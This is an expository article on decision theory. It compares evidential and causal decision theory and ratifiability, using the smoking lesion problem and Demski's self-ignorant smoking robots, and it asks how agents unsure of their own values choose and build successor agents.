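# How agents with uncertain values choose and signal through successor agents

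## The question and the example of the smoking robots

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Much of the subject deals with uncertain beliefs, but theorists usually treat the agent's wants as fixed. They write down a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and assume the agent knows this function too. In a small body of work, theorists drop that assumption and study how an agent should act if it cannot look up its own utility function, or is unsure which of several is its own.

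An agent that is uncertain of its values can hand its decisions to another agent. For example, a robot that does not know whether it likes smoking can decide for itself whether to smoke a cigarette, or it can build another robot and leave the decision to that one. The new robot is its successor, an agent that the first agent builds, or turns itself into, to make later decisions in its place. To write down the successor's goals, the first robot seems to need to know its own values, which it does not. If it writes down goals anyway, it may learn something about itself from what it chose, and it may not like what it learns.

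There is little direct discussion of this predicament. Most of it goes back to posts that Abram Demski, who works on the theory of idealised agents, published in 2017, and to readers' comments on them.

### Two ways of not knowing one's values

The term "uncertain values" can refer to two different conditions, which are easily confused. We can distinguish them by dividing the agent into parts. Its world-model holds its beliefs, and its decision calculation combines those beliefs with its real utility function to rank the available actions.

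A self-ignorant agent's decisions depend on a fact about itself that is missing from its world-model. Here that fact is its utility function. The agent's decision calculation always uses the correct utility function, but the agent can only guess what that function is. A robot asked whether it likes smoking could therefore only give a probability.

An agent with open uncertainty assigns a probability to each of several candidate utility functions and takes all of them into account when it chooses, with no hidden function determining the ranking.

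The difference affects what the agents do. Suppose that smoking is worth +10 under one utility function and −1 under another, that nothing else is at stake, and that three robots all give each function a probability of one half. A robot with open uncertainty that weighs the two scores equally gets 4.5 for smoking, so it smokes. A self-ignorant robot whose real function is the +10 one gets 10, so it also smokes. A self-ignorant robot with the −1 function gets −1, so it doesn't smoke. Although all three have the same beliefs about themselves, the two self-ignorant robots act differently, and each could learn something about its real function by watching what it does.

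### Evidence and influence

Whether an agent should care about learning things in that way is an old dispute, between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Both tell the agent to pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They differ in the probabilities. Write a for an action, o for an outcome, U for the utility function and P for the agent's probabilities. Then an agent that follows EDT ranks actions by

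E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

and an agent that follows CDT ranks them by

E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability the agent would give to o on learning that it had taken action a. EDT thus ranks an action by the outcome to be expected on receiving that piece of news. CDT ranks it by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the agent cannot influence.

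The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe the operation as setting only the action to a, then following the arrows outward from it and recomputing whatever they reach. Everything else keeps the probability it had, including the causes of the action, such as the agent's character or upbringing. One can also picture the operation as cutting the arrows into the action and then updating in the ordinary way.

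Ordinary language marks the same contrast. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates it with the supposition that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If Germany did have them, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since he is known not to have used any. If Germany had acquired them, he would probably have used them. EDT evaluates actions in the first way and CDT in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday example, in which an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If a sensible agent took the $1, she probably had a good reason (perhaps a strange man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills). But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would simply be poorer.

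When an action correlates only with the things it causes, the two formulas give the same answer. They give different answers when the action is a symptom of something that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls an action that looks attractive only as a symptom "auspicious but not efficacious".

### The smoking lesion

The standard example of an auspicious but useless act is refusing a cigarette in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980). In this problem, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, in 99 per cent of cases, also gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. The agent cannot observe whether she has the lesion and can do nothing about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her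 and escaping the cancer $1,000,000, with dollars standing for units of utility. She must decide whether to smoke.

Under CDT she should smoke. Let p be her probability of getting the cancer. Smoking doesn't change p, so its expected value is (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is 1,000 more than the expected value of refraining.

Under EDT, p may differ between the two acts. Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion. A smoker's chance of cancer is then 89.2 per cent and a non-smoker's 10.8 per cent. Smoking scores 109,000 and refraining 892,000, so she refrains and forgoes 1,000 that she could have had at no risk. With these stakes, she would refrain even if the lesion rate were only a little over a tenth of a percentage point higher among smokers than among non-smokers.

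The example is based on an older story, recounted in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and the cancer, and assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. It seems that customers who followed EDT should have quit anyway, which strikes most people as odd. If a person cares about having cancer, and not merely about knowing that she has it, she seems to have no reason to make her life worse to suppress the evidence.

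Causal decision theorists needed an example like the smoking lesion problem because many thought their original one, Newcomb's problem, had backfired. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave behind $1,000 that is in plain view. Followers of CDT take everything and usually get $1,000, while followers of EDT leave the $1,000 and usually get the million. Followers of EDT can then ask the others why they are not rich. They have no similar challenge in the smoking lesion problem, because abstaining makes no one healthier. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski says this is why the problem is popular as a justification for CDT, though he does not think it is a good one.

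The smoking lesion example had a known difficulty. An agent who loves smoking presumably notices her craving, which is already evidence about the lesion. Giving in to the craving adds no further evidence, so her probability of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, and EDT lets her smoke. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence. A short forum post, *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, reaches the conclusion in its title but adds that the example does distinguish the two theories for an agent that cannot perfectly introspect.

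Demski's own objection is that the problem is ill-posed because its assumptions do not fit together. The agent is supposed to believe that people with the lesion smoke more often than people without it. But if everyone in the story follows EDT and holds this belief, they all conclude that smoking would be bad news and refrain. Nobody smokes, with or without the lesion, so the correlation does not exist. Statistics about the general public would not solve this, since they describe people who choose in some other way. What an EDT agent should infer from its own smoking depends on how agents like it behave, but the classic problem fixes the inference in advance, regardless of their behaviour. Demski notes that Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), find a similar fault in a related puzzle, Murder Lesion.

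### The robots

Demski sets out to steelman the smoking lesion, that is, to build the strongest version of an argument he has doubts about. He suggests that EDT and CDT would agree if an agent could take account of everything that feeds into its decision. Real agents often cannot. When an agent can't see some input, its own action counts as evidence about that input, which leads EDT to choose wrongly. CDT avoids the mistake by ignoring that evidence. Demski calls this idea no more than plausible. To test it, he needs agents that can't see an important input, and he picks the utility function.

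Demski's robots are completely self-ignorant in the sense given above. They have no access to their own source code. They also cannot introspect, meaning that the world-model cannot observe the decision calculation and infer anything about the utility function from the resulting numbers. This removes the tickle defence, because a robot that craves a cigarette cannot notice the craving. It can learn what it values only from its actions. Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent and offers it as a toy example. Whether any real agent resembles it is a separate question.

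The factory has produced equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and non-smoke-lovers value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Both types value their own destruction at −100. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and spares every non-smoke-lover. He identifies the smoke-lovers from a list of their serial numbers. The robots cannot remove or hide their numbers, and they have never seen the list, so a robot cannot learn its type from its own number. Every robot knows everything in this paragraph, but not which type it is.

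| Utility function | Action | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter spares the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | Smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover | Does not smoke | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover | Smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover | Does not smoke | −100 | 0 |

Half of these entries never come true. The hunter spares no smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover in fact ends up with −90 or −100, and a non-smoke-lover with −1 or 0. The other entries matter because the robots do not know their type. Let s be the probability, according to a robot's world-model, that it is a smoke-lover, and therefore that the hunter will destroy it. Before the robot has done anything, s is one half. A smoke-lover's decision calculation takes s from the world-model and the utilities from the smoke-lover's rows, and arrives at

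smoking: 10 − 100s  
not smoking: −100s.

A non-smoke-lover's calculation uses its own rows and arrives at

smoking: −1 − 100s  
not smoking: −100s.

In its calculations, the smoke-lover allows for the possibility that it is a non-smoke-lover, whom the hunter would spare, yet it values being spared with a cigarette at +10, as only a smoke-lover would. This peculiar combination results from the robot's self-ignorance, which is part of its design. In this example, EDT and CDT disagree only about whether s may take one value in the line for smoking and another in the line for not smoking.

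The robots correspond closely to the people in the older story, with a robot's type in place of the lesion and the hunter in place of the cancer. But any correlation between smoking and being a smoke-lover must now come from the robots' own choices, all made by the same decision theory, instead of being stipulated. This is how the repair answers the charge of being ill-posed. If no robot ever smoked, however, P(o | a) for smoking would be undefined, since there would be no smokers to form a belief about. Demski therefore considers EDT robots that explore, taking each action with some small probability ε, however badly it ranks.

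### Handing the decision on

Successors first come up in the comments under *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. Demski had argued that the robots would gain nothing by choosing a policy once, at the start of their lives, and keeping to it. A commenter replied that Demski is right if a policy has to be a self-sufficient program, but that a robot might instead choose a program with "oracle access" to the part of the robot that computes utilities. Such a program could use a fact that the robot's world-model has never contained.

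There are two sorts of successor. A successor with utility access consults the builder's true utility function. The builder need not know what that function is, and a smoke-lover and a non-smoke-lover could both order such a successor in the same words. A successor with a written utility function has goals that the builder specifies in its code, such as −1 for smoking and −100 for destruction. The builder knows what it has written but not whether this matches what it really values. For both sorts, the simplest assumption is that the successor takes over the builder's serial number along with its decisions, so building one never changes which robots the hunter destroys.

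The question is whether building a successor reveals what the builder values. A robot that doesn't know its own values ranks possible successors with the same hidden utility function that it uses to rank cigarettes. If smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers end up writing different goals into their successors, a robot can infer its own type from the successor it builds. An agent that treats its actions as evidence may therefore choose its successor partly for what the choice would reveal to it about itself, which is self-signalling. The hunter would learn nothing new from the successor because he has his list, but observers without a list might draw the same inference as the robot.

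A robot that knew its own utility function could copy it into a successor, so it would give up no utility for a successor able to consult the original. A robot that does not know its utility function can gain from such a successor, because the right decision about smoking is worth ten points to a smoke-lover and one to a non-smoke-lover. How much of that gain it would give up depends on what it expects the successor to do with what it finds, and the robot has to form that expectation without knowing whether it is a smoke-lover.

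A robot could also create a successor by altering its own program, exchanging EDT for CDT or giving its world-model access to the utility function. It may not have any reason to do so. One might think that an agent following a sound decision theory would never want to exchange it for another, and Yudkowsky and Soares object to CDT on the grounds that an agent following it would, given the chance, rewrite itself to use some other theory in future dilemmas. The smoking robots' choice is further complicated because they must judge the proposed change using beliefs that leave out their utility functions.

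## The evidential and the causal answer

Before a robot can judge a successor, it needs a rule for what to infer from its own actions, and EDT and CDT supply different rules. Both have able defenders, but a smoke-lover that follows either one passes up ten units of utility in some version of the example.

### The case for EDT

Evidentialists, who defend EDT, argue that an agent should judge an action by what she would expect once she had taken it, because she will then know that she has. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defended EDT in a 2014 book, adds that an agent needs only beliefs and desires to follow EDT. To follow CDT she also needs a view about what causes what, and philosophers have never agreed on what causation is. Ahmed therefore puts the burden of proof on causalists, who defend CDT, to find a case in which attention to causes leads to better choices.

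Their first candidate was Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works it out for a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. Under EDT the two options score

closed box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000  
both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

Under CDT the agent uses the same probability, m, that the closed box contains the million for both choices. Taking the closed box alone then scores 1,000,000m and taking both scores 1,000,000m + 1,000, so whatever m is, she takes both. Evidentialists reply that people who leave the $1,000 nearly always end up richer than people who take it.

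Causalists answer that the two groups had different opportunities. Someone who leaves the $1,000 usually gets $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000, while someone who takes it usually had a choice between $1,000 and nothing. Kment sets out a related argument that many find persuasive. If the agent could look inside the closed box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. She knows this without looking, and it seems that she should defer to the choice she would make if better informed.

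The causalist's reply that the predictor rewards irrationality loses some of its force when no predictor has arranged the prizes. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program are in separate rooms and receive identical inputs. Each copy can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Neither can affect what the other does, so under CDT each takes the $1,000. But the copies cannot choose differently, so they will end up with either $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each, and under EDT each sends the money.

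Ahmed gives an example that involves neither a predictor nor a copy, and Kment simplifies it slightly. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and both options are bets on whether the state of the universe at noon yesterday, combined with the laws, makes her keep it down.

| Action | Past and laws make her keep it down | They do not |
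|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keeps it down | +$1 | −$10 |

She cannot influence the past or the laws, so under CDT she gives the first column the same probability, c, for both actions. Raising her arm scores 11c − 1 and keeping it down scores 11c − 10, so she raises it whatever the value of c. But she is certain to lose a dollar if she raises it, because then the past and the laws did not make her keep it down. Under EDT, raising it scores −1 and keeping it down scores +1, which are the amounts she will get. Kment accepts that Newcomb's problem supports CDT, but agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down.

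Ahmed relies on the tickle defence in the smoking lesion case. He argues that any realistic lesion would affect the agent's choice through desires and beliefs that she already knows she has when she starts to deliberate.

People can easily underrate how much an EDT agent takes into account, as an exchange under *Smoking Lesion Steelman* illustrates. A commenter imagined a mission with an even chance of success, worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. At a loss of 10, the agent can first run a computation that moves its probability of success to 99 per cent or to 1 per cent. Its best plan is to run the computation and go ahead only if the result is good, which is worth 34.5 on average. Going ahead without the computation is worth −450. The commenter thought an EDT agent would be tempted to skip the computation, because agents that attempt the mission have usually seen the good result,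 and so attempting it would seem to be good news, worth 89.

Demski replied that the agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it has not run the computation. If it ever goes ahead without the computation while exploring, it will see how badly that turns out. The commenter later conceded that the example rested on a confusion, and kept it only to show how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT recommend different actions.

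The smoking robots are badly designed in the required way, and the tickle defence is not open to them.

### The case for CDT

Causalists hold that people act in order to bring things about, which an evidentialist would reject. Demski set out to test the idea that CDT corrects a mistake EDT agents make when they cannot see some input. This idea starts from assumptions both sides accept. He thought he got it from an academic paper but could not find which one.

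Let i stand for everything that feeds into the decision. An agent's action correlates with things it does not cause only because both are connected to i. If the agent knows i, the action carries no further information about those things, and P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) are equal. If it does not know i, it has to average over the possibilities, and the two theories give them different weights:

Evidential decision theory (EDT) calculates the probability of an outcome o given an action a as P(o | a) = Σ P(o | a, i) · P(i | a), where the sum is over i. Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces P(i | a) with P(i), which gives P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | a, i) · P(i). The two can therefore differ when the action is evidence about i.

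Under EDT, the agent weights each possible input by its probability given the action. Under CDT, the agent uses the input's prior probability instead, which removes a connection between action and input that would have disappeared anyway if the agent had been able to observe the input.

A commenter under *Smoking Lesion Steelman* made much the same argument using causal diagrams. If the only arrows into an action come from internal states that the agent can observe, cutting those arrows changes nothing. Demski found this plausible but not obvious. He thought nobody had a good account of causal diagrams for logical facts, such as what a given program will output.

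The robots' hidden input is their utility function. Suppose a smoke-lover could ask someone its type before deciding. If told "smoke-lover", it would compare −90 with −100 and smoke. If told (falsely) "non-smoke-lover", it would compare +10 with 0 and also smoke. It therefore seems that it should smoke without asking. This is the same argument as the one about looking inside the closed box, except that here there is no predictor who might have filled the box according to the agent's choice. Demski hoped that someone might make the idea precise enough to persuade even an EDT agent, which could admit to missing an input without first accepting CDT.

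### What the robots do

A CDT robot gives s, its probability of being a smoke-lover, the value one half throughout. A smoke-lover's decision calculation arrives at

smoking: 10 − 100 × 0.5 = −40  
not smoking: −100 × 0.5 = −50,

so it smokes. A non-smoke-lover compares −51 with −50 and refrains. These scores are far from what the robots will actually get, but the difference between the two actions is right in each case, and it would be the same for any other value of s.

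An EDT robot's choice depends on s₁, the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it smokes, and s₀, the probability given that it does not. A smoke-lover compares the expected utility of smoking, 10 − 100s₁, with that of refraining, −100s₀. It prefers to smoke if s₁ exceeds s₀ by less than 0.1, and to refrain if the gap is larger. The threshold is 0.1 because the pleasure of smoking is worth a tenth as much as avoiding destruction.

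The values of s₁ and s₀ depend on the robots' choices, which in turn depend on those values. Suppose first that robots smoke only by exploration, at the small rate ε. Smokers are then a random sample of the robots, and s₁ and s₀ both equal one half. For a smoke-lover, smoking scores −40 and refraining −50, so smoke-lovers would start to smoke. Now suppose that all smoke-lovers smoke and non-smoke-lovers smoke only by exploration. Then s₁ is almost 1 and s₀ almost 0. For a smoke-lover, smoking scores about −90 and refraining about 0, so smoke-lovers would stop.

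The robots settle between these patterns, at the point where a smoke-lover is indifferent. Say that smoke-lovers smoke at k times the exploration rate. As long as smoking is rare, nearly all robots of both types abstain, so s₀ stays at about one half. For indifference, s₁ must be 0.6. When the two types are equally common, s₁ = k / (k + 1), which equals 0.6 when k is 1.5. Smoke-lovers therefore smoke at a rate of 1.5ε, and their two actions score

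smoking: 10 − 100 × 0.6 = −50  
not smoking: −100 × 0.5 = −50.

With an exploration rate of 1 per cent, about 100 of every 10,000 non-smoke-lovers and about 150 of every 10,000 smoke-lovers would smoke. If smoke-lovers smoked less than this, smoking would be weaker evidence and they would smoke more, and if they smoked more, it would be stronger evidence and they would smoke less. Demski suggests that a little random noise in the robots' calculations could keep them near this balance, since a robot whose actions are exactly tied has no reason to prefer either one. Non-smoke-lovers smoke only through exploration, because smoking scores −61 for them and refraining scores −50.

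Demski describes this equilibrium without giving numbers. A commenter worked out the general case, in which a share n of the robots are smoke-lovers, and checked it with a short computer simulation. While smoking is rare, s₀ is approximately n, so a smoke-lover is indifferent when s₁ = n + 0.1. By Bayes' theorem,

kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1.

Solving for k gives

k = (n + 0.1)(1 − n) / (n(0.9 − n)) = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²).

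This works only if n is below 0.9, because s₁ cannot exceed 1. If more than nine tenths of the robots are smoke-lovers, a robot that abstains is already almost sure that the hunter will come for it, and abstaining offers little comfort. Smoke-lovers then smoke with a substantial probability p. Nearly all smokers are smoke-lovers, so s₁ is about 1 and a smoke-lover is indifferent when s₀ is 0.9:

(1 − p)n / (1 − pn) = 0.9, which gives p = 10 − 9/n.

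Four values of n show the pattern.

| Share of smoke-lovers, n | How often smoke-lovers smoke | s₁ (given smoking) | s₀ (given abstaining) | Score of either action for a smoke-lover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25ε | 0.2 | 0.1 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5ε | 0.6 | 0.5 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 2.25ε | 0.9 | 0.8 | −80 |
| 0.95 | about 53% of the time | 1 | 0.9 | −90 |

In the first three rows, an EDT smoke-lover almost never smokes. It gives up 10 units to avoid evidence that it is a robot the hunter will destroy, and the hunter destroys it anyway. It ends up with −100, while a CDT smoke-lover ends up with −90. Non-smoke-lovers do equally well under either theory, apart from occasional exploration. Evidentialists judge the theories in Newcomb's problem by which agent does better, and by that test CDT wins here.

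An evidentialist might object that the test compares the wrong groups. In Newcomb's problem, people who leave the $1,000 do better than people who take it. Robots that smoke do better only when smoke-lovers are compared with other smoke-lovers, and an EDT robot cannot tell that it belongs to that group. This is true, and it explains why the robot makes the mistake, but it doesn't make abstaining any more useful, because the hunter's list is the same whatever the robot does.

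### A case where smoking pays only for the doomed

Johannes Treutlein, commenting under *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, kept the robots' ignorance but changed what they value. His robots do not mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover values smoking at +10 but later falls ill, which it values at −100. It therefore gains from smoking only if the hunter destroys it before the illness sets in. Non-smoke-lovers gain nothing from smoking.

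| Utility function | Action | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter spares the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | Smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover | Does not smoke | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover | Smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Non-smoke-lover | Does not smoke | 0 | 0 |

(Another commenter pointed out that a non-smoke-lover destroyed before the illness should get 0 for smoking. That still gives it no reason to smoke.)

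The hunter again destroys every smoke-lover and nobody else, so smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover. But a CDT smoke-lover that gives s the value one half calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that a non-smoke-lover would have no reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, and the hunter will destroy it before it can fall ill. Smoking scores about +10, so it smokes and gains the 10 units that the CDT robot forgoes this time.

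The EDT robot's success depends on what other robots do, which Treutlein's figure leaves out. Suppose that both types smoke only by exploration. Half of all smokers are then smoke-lovers, so smoking scores −40 under EDT as well, and neither type chooses to smoke. For smoking to score above zero, s₁ must be more than 0.9, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke more than nine times as often as non-smoke-lovers. Once they do, smoke-lovers will keep choosing to smoke, but a population that learns only by counting smokers might never reach that point. Treutlein's robots reach it by reasoning about who could want to smoke. That inference is sound if a robot can tell a deliberate choice from exploration.

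Even with this qualification, the example exposes a gap in the case for CDT. In Demski's version, a smoke-lover should smoke for any value of s, so CDT gets the right answer by holding s steady. In Treutlein's version, smoking scores 100s − 90, so it is worthwhile only if s is more than 0.9. A smoke-lover that could see its type would set s to 1 and smoke. Like an informed robot, the CDT robot avoids thinking that it can influence its type, but it still has to decide with an estimate of one half. Treutlein adds that improving the estimate would not fully remove the difficulty unless the robot became certain. With s at 0.99, for example, CDT would still recommend abstaining if the penalty for illness were more than 1,000.

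Treutlein suspects that the robots' calculation is wrong because it combines the probability of being a non-smoke-lover with the utilities of a smoke-lover. He proposes a corrected formula that avoids this. Whether or not he is right, his example makes it hard to argue that CDT is simply the correct way to handle a hidden input.

### The magic sword

One commenter thought that CDT gets Treutlein's case right, and retold it to make this clearer. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, and nobody is certain which kind they are. An enchanted sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which good people value at +10, and afflicts an evil person with lifelong itching, at −100. For a good person, the payoffs are the same as the smoke-lover's. Taking the sword is worth +10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil, and leaving it is worth 0.

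The commenter argues that if most people in the kingdom are evil, a good person with no other information about herself would be foolish to pick up the sword, because she would probably itch for the rest of her life. (With these payoffs, she should leave it unless at least nine tenths of people are good.) A real person could do better by imagining herself with the sword and noticing a warm feeling that an evil person would not have, but this uses information that the problem does not include. Where people can't introspect at all, the commenter sees a strong intuitive case for leaving the sword alone.

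The two stories use the same numbers, yet oddly smoking seems better in one and caution in the other. This may be partly because they take different points of view. Treutlein tells readers that the robot is a smoke-lover and lets them see what would be best for it, while the sword story puts them in the position of someone who doesn't know whether they are good. But neither point of view answers the EDT agent's argument. If only good people ever decide to take the sword, deciding to take it is evidence of being good. This follows from the description of the problem and doesn't depend on any warm feelings. The commenter could reply that good people in the kingdom have no habit of taking the sword, and that if they all leave it alone, nobody's decision is evidence of being good.

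The intuition about the sword therefore only weakly supports CDT, and the intuition about the cigarette only weakly supports EDT. Theorists were still arguing in 2026 about how much any such verdict should count. On one view, saying that someone should leave the sword only means that she has better reasons to leave it than to take it, so the judgement cannot be a further reason. It has to be assessed by whether those reasons are good. Here, the reason to leave the sword is that she might be evil, and the reason to take it is that her own decision would make this unlikely.

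### The forgetful football fan

Demski later gave an example in which that kind of evidence is harder to dismiss. A football fan always forgets which team is his favourite. He loves having his own team's merchandise and hates having any other team's. He knows that when he buys merchandise on impulse, he nearly always picks his favourite team's. He is standing in front of mugs for several teams and has to decide whether to buy one.

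Demski gives no figures, but we can supply some. Say that there are four mugs, that the right one is worth +10 and a wrong one −10, and that 95 per cent of the fan's purchases turn out to be right. Under EDT, each mug he might buy scores

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9.

Under CDT, the favourite team is a hidden cause of his choice, so he must ignore what the choice would reveal about it. Each mug then has one chance in four of being the right one and scores

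0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5.

Since buying nothing scores 0, he leaves without a mug, although he knows that he would almost certainly have picked one he loved.

Demski adds a minute bonus to the score of any purchase involving the favourite team. This answers a possible objection that an agent who strictly follows EDT or CDT has no impulses, so the correlation is as baseless as the one in the classic smoking lesion. Under EDT, all the mugs are tied, so the bonus leads the fan to buy his favourite team's mug. Under CDT, they are also tied, but their score is too far below zero for the bonus to make a difference.

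The reply about the sword does not easily apply to the fan. The commenter could set aside a warm feeling as information from outside the problem, but the fan's record of good purchases is part of the problem. The fan also need not believe that buying a mug will change which team he supports. His choice already reflects a fact that is missing from his beliefs, and a sensible decision rule should let him benefit from it.

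### Where the dispute stands

Treutlein's comment nearly led Demski to give up on CDT. Later, after collecting the arguments on both sides, he ended up much closer to CDT than he had expected. He thinks the two theories make opposite mistakes. An EDT agent confuses evidence with influence. The smoke-lover that abstains is right that smoking would be a sign of its type, but it acts as if abstaining could change what the hunter does. A CDT agent avoids this confusion by discarding the evidence along with the influence, so the fan doesn't get a mug.

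Demski also gives examples that are less contrived than the robots. Sam Eisenstat suggested to him that the consistency of an agent's own logic might be an input the agent cannot observe. An agent might reason that a certain action would show its logic to be inconsistent, and avoid the action as if doing so could keep its logic consistent. CDT seems to correct this mistake, since no action can have that effect, although Demski was unsure whether a well-built agent would ever face the problem. His other example counts against CDT. A cosmic ray can strike a computer and change the result of a calculation, so a machine that finds itself choosing something bizarre has good reason to suspect a malfunction and shut down. A CDT agent might be unable to draw this conclusion because it might cut the connection between its choice and the malfunction.

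Academic philosophers have also come to doubt that either theory is right in every case. Kment takes Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's bets to show that each fails somewhere, and proposes a hybrid. He begins with the facts that an agent's decision does not affect, such as the past. An option, he argues, is as good as the outcomes to be expected if she takes it while those facts remain as they actually are, and she should evaluate it on the assumption that they leave room for it. If the unaffected facts determine her action, this amounts to following EDT. If they do not, it amounts to following CDT. An agent who gives probability d to the first possibility should therefore score an action as

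d × (its EDT score if those facts determine her action) + (1 − d) × (its CDT score if they do not).

In Ahmed's bet, d is 1, so she keeps her arm down and wins her dollar.

Leaving exploration aside, a smoking robot's program, beliefs and utility function determine whether it smokes, and its decision affects none of them. Under the hybrid, a robot that was certain of this would set d to 1 and follow EDT, so a smoke-lover would again give up smoking without any benefit. Someone who finds this unacceptable could reject the hybrid, or could argue that agents who do not know their own values are too peculiar to count against it. Kment leaves several other philosophers' counterexamples to CDT for future work.

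Demski looks for a remedy that doesn't depend on whether the action was determined. He wants the smoke-lover to learn from its own choice without supposing that the choice affects its type. He proposes that an agent first take into account what its choice reveals, then check whether that choice is still the best when judged by its effects alone.

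## Choosing only what survives learning that one chose it

Demski's proposal turned out to be a version of an older idea called ratifiability. To test an action, the agent supposes that she has chosen it and updates her beliefs accordingly, as under EDT. She then uses those beliefs to compare the effects of all her options, as under CDT. The action is ratifiable if no other option now looks better.

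Write E[U | a, do(b)] for the expected utility of bringing about b, according to the beliefs the agent would have on learning that she had chosen a. An action a is ratifiable when

E[U | a, do(a)] ≥ E[U | a, do(b)] for every available action b.

Demski first required the chosen action to be the single best one, and later allowed ties.

### Jeffrey and Skyrms

Demski took the idea from the game-theoretic concept of correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, an outsider privately tells each player what to do, and no player, having heard her own instruction, would rather do something else. Demski expected that someone had already applied this to individual decisions, and he later recognised his rule in the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

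Jeffrey set out an evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Newcomb's problem convinced him that the theory sometimes recommends the wrong act, so he added ratifiability in the second edition (1983) to correct it. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent who supposes that she has taken only the closed box is 99 per cent sure that it contains the million. Keeping to that choice scores 990,000, but taking both boxes would score 991,000, so taking only the closed box is not ratifiable. If she supposes that she has taken both, keeping to that choice scores 11,000 and switching scores 10,000, so taking both is ratifiable.

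Jeffrey stated the condition informally. Brian Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made it precise by dividing the world into states, K, which the agent cannot influence but which together with her action determine what she gets. The scores are then

Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an act a as Σ P(K | a) · U(a, K), weighting the utility of a in each state of the world K by the probability of K given a. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the unconditional probability of K instead, so it scores a as Σ P(K) · U(a, K). Once the agent learns that it chose a, CDT scores an alternative b as Σ P(K | a) · U(b, K).

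If b is the same action as a, the last formula becomes the first, so a ratifiable action a gets the same score as it does under EDT. The agent scores its rivals using the beliefs that go with a, whereas an EDT agent would use the beliefs that go with each rival. Once she has chosen the ratifiable action and updated on that choice, it is also the best choice under CDT. Skyrms proves that this holds even if her beliefs keep changing while she deliberates, provided that her beliefs about the states given each action change smoothly and the action remains ratifiable until she acts.

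The agent needs causal judgement to decide which states she cannot influence. An evidentialist who adopts ratifiability therefore gives up the advantage Ahmed claimed for EDT, that it needs only beliefs and desires. Skyrms adds that an agent who has identified these states could simply calculate the CDT scores, which makes ratifiability seem like an unnecessary step. This objection is fair for Newcomb's problem, but less so for the smoking robots and the football fan, who can learn something they need from their own choices. Jeffrey kept looking for a way to do without causal notions. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he suggests that how an agent's probabilities change can show whether she sees one event as promoting another.

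### Testing the robots' choices

A robot can apply the test without introspection, because its decision calculation needs only what the world-model would believe given each action. Suppose that smoke-lovers smoke and non-smoke-lovers do not, and ignore exploration. A smoke-lover's decision calculation then arrives at these scores:

| What the robot has learned | s | Smoking | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
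| Nothing yet | 0.5 | −40 | −50 |
| That it chose to smoke | 1 | −90 | −100 |
| That it chose not to smoke | 0 | +10 | 0 |

A CDT robot uses only the top row. An EDT robot compares smoking in the middle row, at −90, with not smoking in the bottom row, at 0, and refrains. A ratifying robot compares the two options within each row. If it loves smoking, it would rather smoke whichever option it has chosen, so smoking passes and not smoking fails. For a non-smoke-lover, smoking is worse by 1 in every row, so only not smoking passes. The robots therefore behave as we supposed they would.

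A ratifying smoke-lover ends up with −90, like a CDT smoke-lover, but its forecast is more accurate. The CDT robot expects −40, whereas the ratifying robot realises that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter is coming, and smokes anyway.

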